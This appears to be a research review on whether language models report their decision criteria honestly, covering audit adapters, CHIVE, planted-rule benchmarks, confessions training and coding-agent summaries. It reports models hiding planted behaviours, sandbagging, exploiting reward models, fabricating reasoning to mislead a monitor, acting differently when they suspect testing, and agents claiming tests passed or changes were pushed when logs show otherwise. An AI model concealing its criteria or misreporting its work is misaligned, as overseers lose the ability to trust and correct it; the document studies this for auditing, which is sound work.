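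The researchers tested the adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, which had been trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. An investigating agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads internal values. The adapter produced a correct description of the hidden behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

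Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On behaviours held out from training, the rate of correct descriptions was 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly draws out information that the models already contain.

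The adapter also produces false reports. A model with none of the behaviours from the adapter's training tends to claim some of them anyway. In models that deliberately underperform in tests, which is called sandbagging, 33.0% of responses described something like it, as did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that do not sandbag. If an auditor examined equal numbers of both kinds of model, about a third of these descriptions would be false alarms.

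The reports also depend on which behaviours the adapter was trained on. Adding models with harmless behaviours to its training lowered the rate at which it identified harmful ones in AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that seeing so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harm.

An accurate list of behaviours may also omit the criterion behind them. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. The test model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without the adapter. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

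### Guiding an explanation with attribution

If a model already contains the relevant information, it may be possible to improve its explanations without training. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, use a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to score how much each token in the question contributed to the answer. While the model writes its explanation, they increase its attention to the high-scoring tokens:

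new attention = old attention + *α* × relevance.

They set the strength, *α*, as high as they can without making the text repetitive and apply the change in only three middle layers of the network.

They tested this on exam questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, and counted how often the explanation mentioned relying on the hint. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with two prompts. One asked for the reasons behind the choice, and the other asked the model to specify any hint from outside the question.

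| Hint | Simple prompt, before | After | Prompt asking about hints, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from unauthorised access | 8.6% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Answer in metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| Professor's opinion | 36.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |

The method helped in every case, but changing the prompt helped more for three of the four hints. Adjusting *α* separately for each explanation raised some of the rates further, including the rate for grading code with the simple prompt, which rose to 34.0%.

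These figures come from a benchmark that contains only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that always attributed its answer to a hint would score 100%. Testing the method on hints that had no effect would show whether it makes explanations more accurate or only makes models more likely to mention hints.

### Rewarding explanations can teach concealment

Developers often train models with a reward model that is given only the prompt and the response. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how this can favour models that conceal how they made a decision. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people with various jobs, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. The reward model can detect a violation if the response admits to using a stereotype, but it can't distinguish a model that used one silently from a model that followed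 the instruction.

The researchers called an explanation unfaithful if the model gave the stereotypical answer, changed it when "person" replaced the job title, and never acknowledged the stereotype. Training on one reward model's preferences raised the share of unfaithful responses from 13.7% to 20.8%. When the researchers took the majority of 16 responses to each question, the share rose from 14.1% to 25%. Training on a different reward model's preferences produced no such increase, so the effect depends on what the reward model prefers.

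To fix this, they gave the reward model the result of the job-title test. If replacing the title changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response admitting the use of a stereotype before the reward model scored it. Unfaithful responses fell to 10.7%, or 7.5% by majority. In a second task, where the model had to solve maths problems without using a solution in the prompt, the fix helped less, and one version of it made the results slightly worse.

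Training the chain of thought raises a similar danger. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read the model's reasoning throughout training, and the model learned to fabricate reasoning that misled the monitor. Hase and Potts's reward is safer in one respect, because it checks the simulator's prediction against the model's actual answer, so concealing a tested cue lowers the model's reward. But it doesn't discourage the model from concealing influences that no test covers.

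Plunkett and colleagues reply that developers can train a model's reports without training its chain of thought. The model would practise describing its criteria in separate answers. This practice might also improve its chain of thought, though they have not tested this.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that OpenAI has tried, called confessions. After a task, the model writes a second output that reports any violations and is rewarded only for honesty. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line", except that a model that confesses keeps any reward its bad behaviour earned. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers used this procedure in a quarter of GPT-5's training episodes in the experiment.

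Separating the rewards removes the incentive that Ferreira and colleagues identified, but someone still has to judge honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that the training works without labels showing whether a violation occurred. It rewards the model for a structured account backed by evidence, and OpenAI thinks a true account is usually easier to produce than a false one. That is plausible when the evidence is a file the model edited, but less so for a decision criterion, which leaves no such trace and is easy to misreport convincingly.

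Training a model's reports separately can also change its decisions, because the same parameters produce both. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on explanations alone changed the model's answers considerably.

### Telling accurate reports from persuasive ones

An evaluation has to include criteria that made no difference. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that the inserted word changed the decision in half of the cases. Always mentioning the word and never mentioning it both give a correlation of zero. The researchers also checked whether the trained models copied more of the prompt to guarantee a mention, and found that they did not. The models did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which reduces false claims but may also leave out context that a reader needs.

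The evaluator should also compare the model's decisions before and after training, because a report can become accurate when training changes the decision to match it. Such a report would be true of the trained model but would not show how the original model decided. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models using labels for which words had influenced the original model, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions shifting towards those labels.

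The most informative test is again to change a criterion after report training and see whether the report changes to match. Researchers could fine-tune the safety-policy model on answers alone until its risk threshold moves from 70 to 50, then ask for the threshold again. Guo and colleagues' nonsense questions are a similar test, but they concern the effect of a hint rather than a threshold.

To detect concealment, researchers could plant two criteria that influence decisions equally, one harmless and one that the model has been told not to use. If the model has learned to report its criteria, it should disclose both equally often. If it mainly discloses the harmless one, training has probably taught it what a good explanation looks like. The report training should not have covered either kind of criterion, because the failure on cues that argue against an option shows that learned disclosure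 can be narrow.

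## Whether findings on planted rules hold for deployed models

Many of the precise results on decision criteria come from models that researchers trained to follow a rule they had chosen. Deployed models have no planted rule, so these results help an auditor only if they also hold for models without one.

### An easy case or an artificial one

Zhong and colleagues treat the planted rules in their benchmark, *Pando*, as an easy case. Most internal methods did no better there than using ten labelled cases alone. They accept that success on *Pando* would not guarantee success on harder tasks, but they argue that failure "lower-bounds real-world difficulty", because a method that can't find a three-field rule in a neat description of a car is unlikely to find a vaguer criterion in free text.

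The other view is that planted rules are artificial, so successes and failures in finding them may not carry over to deployed models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. The differences in their activations revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning, even on text that seemed unrelated to it. The paper concludes that these traces are much stronger than those ordinary training would leave. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may therefore be detecting traces of the fine-tuning instead of the behaviour itself.

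How easily internal tools can find a planted habit also depends on how it was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and tuned them so that each habit appeared about equally often, but the ease of finding it still varied greatly. A habit was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how real tendencies form. It was generally hardest to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

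This supports the easy-case view for tools that read internal values, but planted rules are not easier in every respect.

| Difference | Planted rule in *Pando* | Deployed model | Likely effect on the planted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 billion parameters | Often far more | Harder for self-reports, which seem to need large models |
| Number of criteria | One rule with up to four fields | Many tendencies that interact | Easier for every method |
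| Input | Ten named fields | Open text | Easier, especially for gradients, which can score each field's own tokens |
| Origin | Light fine-tuning | Full training | Easier for internal tools, but can leave a model with no words for its rule |

A method's failure on planted rules is therefore a bad sign for its use on deployed models only if the planted setting makes the method's task easier. For example, the empty continuations after "yes, because" in *Pando* are weak evidence of how a large chat model would respond, because such a model hasn't been trained to stop there.

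### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on ordinary models. Its method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviours in a model's answers and edits the prompts to find the causes of those behaviours.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, it was wrong in only 1 of 30, so it was relying on the names instead of the arithmetic. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference. Adding a comment that explained the parameters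 didn't help much either, since Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time.

CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the answers, and defines each one with a fixed yes-or-no question.
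3. An Opus 4.6 agent tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new answers for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go forward.

The researchers use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15.

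The gap between 15 and 50 allows for chance variation, because the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs half the time can easily be off by 18 points in a batch of 30 answers. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had picked each of those edits as worth trying.

Further filters removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effects did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, these filters and balancing the number of true and false claims left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

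### Three tools that did not help

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged how likely each claim was to be true. It received the original conversation, the behaviour's definition and frequency, and a description of the edit. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. All three read the target model's activations, the internal values that model computes at each token.

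- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at a chosen token, with a label for each.

The predictor could not edit the prompt or change the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment instead of predicting it.

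The researchers repeated the test on Gemma with two other predictors. The table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

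No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, on the unfiltered claims, and with more or fewer tool calls. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings but did not succeed.

The predictors did take the interpretability tools into account, and in one case this led to a wrong answer. Gemma had to look up a Twitch channel that the user had not named, and it chose "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool, and changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing it. When Opus 4.8 had only the conversation, it leaned towards the right answer, that the default mattered. It changed its answer after the natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as listing famous streamers, because xqc is one.

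Elsewhere, the same tool's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. It mostly made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict "no effect", which lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for 3 of 479 true claims. It contained weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these added almost nothing to what Opus 4.8 could work out from the conversation.

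### Secrets and rules

The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find behaviours planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeeded because a planted secret stands out. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active inside the model but appear nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the parameter names are visible to everyone, so nothing looks out of place, and the investigator needs to know whether the names caused the mistake.

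The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and they mention others. The activations may not contain the causal link, or may contain it in a form that current tools don't reveal.

*Pando* offers some support for their account. Its rules are planted, but they depend on fields visible in the prompt, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders did not help there either. So whether a behaviour's cause is visible in the input may matter more than whether researchers planted the behaviour. If so, results on planted rules should carry over to deployed models better than results on planted secrets. This is only tentative, because the two studies share just one type of tool.

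CHIVE also leaves out gradients, which performed best of the internal methods in *Pando* and come much closer than a list of active concepts to supplying the missing causal link. Nobody has yet reported how well gradients perform on CHIVE's claims.

Defenders of activation-reading tools often say that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other experiments can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases were published. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For these behaviours at least, the right hypothesis was not hard to think of without the autoencoder.

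### Asking the model about its own surprises

Self-explanations did no better on these behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues gave five observer models the target model's own explanation along with the conversation, but this did not improve the observers' predictions. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had found that explanations from all 18 of their models helped.

The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues used tables of fields. But CHIVE also keeps only behaviours that a capable model found unexpected. A model may describe its ordinary criteria well and still fail to explain its unusual behaviours, so the CHIVE result is only weak evidence against explanations of routine decisions.

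The chain of thought can miss the cause of a choice in the same way. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly overlooked the effect of position when they explained their choice of stockings.

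Training helped with the narrower task of predicting whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer this yes-or-no question about themselves. Both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was when it judged from the conversation. The improvement also extended to hints, which the training had not covered. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of cases where this was true and 9% of cases where it was not.

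However, Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B as well from the same examples, and Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama. The models had probably learned general facts about what influences a chatbot, and showed no sign of using their own criteria. When the researchers trained models to explain themselves in their own words, the explanations helped weak observers. But they misled strong observers because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

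### What coding agents say they did

Many deployed models now work as agents that take a long series of actions and then summarize them for the user. Such a summary is easier to check than a stated reason, because a log records the actions whether or not the agent mentions them.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. The logs held 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. A language model that tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone scored 0.20 out of 1.

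These low scores mostly reflect how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The scoring matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of the actions. A reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else would score 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. A good summary leaves things out, and the study doesn't measure whether these reports left out anything important.

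The agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. When they followed the plan, their reports tended to match the log. The further they departed from it, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). This pattern would arise if agents reported what they had intended to do as if they had done it.

Some of the correlation may come from how the scores are calculated, though. If a log contains few of the kinds of action that plans and reports usually mention, it will match both badly, which raises the score for departing from the plan and the score for resembling it. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, which barely changed the result, but they did not adjust for the kinds of action.

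They also tried, without success, to count false claims by having a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. When the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they accepted only 36% of the claims, while the model had accepted 67%. Agreement was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they drew no conclusions from the model's counts. The 36% figure is not an estimate for reports in general, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules had failed to place.

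One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. Either report would have misled a reader who relied on it, although both were easy to check against the log. The log would contain nothing to verify an agent's claim about why it made a change.

### What system cards report

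Developers' system cards suggest that the newest models describe their actions more honestly. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a large fall in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's card, gives dishonest code summary rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. These findings cover how honestly a model reports what it did, and a model could report that accurately while still giving the wrong reasons for it.

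The evidence on reasons is less reassuring. *Section 4a* reports that Mythos Preview sometimes had internal representations of concealment or rule-breaking when it misbehaved, even though its written reasoning showed no sign of them. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's model, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the model can avoid incriminating itself in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

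Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 links the model's internal states to its choices. An investigator with internal tools examined transcripts of test conversations, and a judge scored from the findings whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape what it did. A score of 6 out of 10 means the tools' readings connect treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

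That is a claim about a decision criterion, and cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the criterion changes the model's behaviour. CHIVE also found that tools of this kind rarely show whether a feature caused a behaviour. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They add that most system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

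They also point out that CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those in system cards. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent its aim more clearly than one that misreads a parameter name. The tools might therefore work better on the first model, but no published result shows this.

### What a decisive test would need

To find out whether results on planted rules hold for natural criteria, researchers would have to test the same methods on both in the same model. They could add a few rules to the data for a large model's full training, as Szablewski and colleagues did on a small scale, and use CHIVE to find natural behaviours in the finished model. If the methods ranked in the same order on both, later studies could use planted rules with more confidence. If gradients worked best on the planted rules but didn't help with the natural ones, auditors could learn little about deployed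 models from *Pando*'s ranking.

Researchers would have to test every method on the same cases. The methods should include plain questions, prefilled answers, the full chain of thought, gradients and a behavioural model fitted to the choices. Each would also have to outperform a capable reader who had only the transcript, which the activation tools failed to do. The cases should include both routine and surprising decisions, because self-explanations may work for one and not the other.

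CHIVE tests whether an edit changes a behaviour, but not where a threshold lies or how much weight a field carries. Researchers could find both by changing one quantity, such as the price in a request for shopping advice, in small steps. They would also need to repeat some cases with and without signs that the model is being tested, since a single sentence about testing changed which attribute mattered most to several models in Chupilkin's war scenarios.

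Access is a bigger obstacle to testing deployed models than cost. Outsiders can't compute gradients for Claude or GPT models or read their full reasoning, so the developer would have to run the test or give someone else access. One CHIVE evaluation run used about $3,300 worth of calls to Claude, and researchers can repeat it when a new model appears. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has already run the pipeline on Qwen3.6-27B.

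Some criteria would remain impossible to check. To find out whether a model behaved well because it believed it was being tested, researchers would have to change only that belief, but any edit that makes a scenario more realistic also changes the scenario. Karvonen and colleagues see checkable behaviours as a stand-in for such cases, where a method earns some trust only if it predicts the checkable behaviours well.
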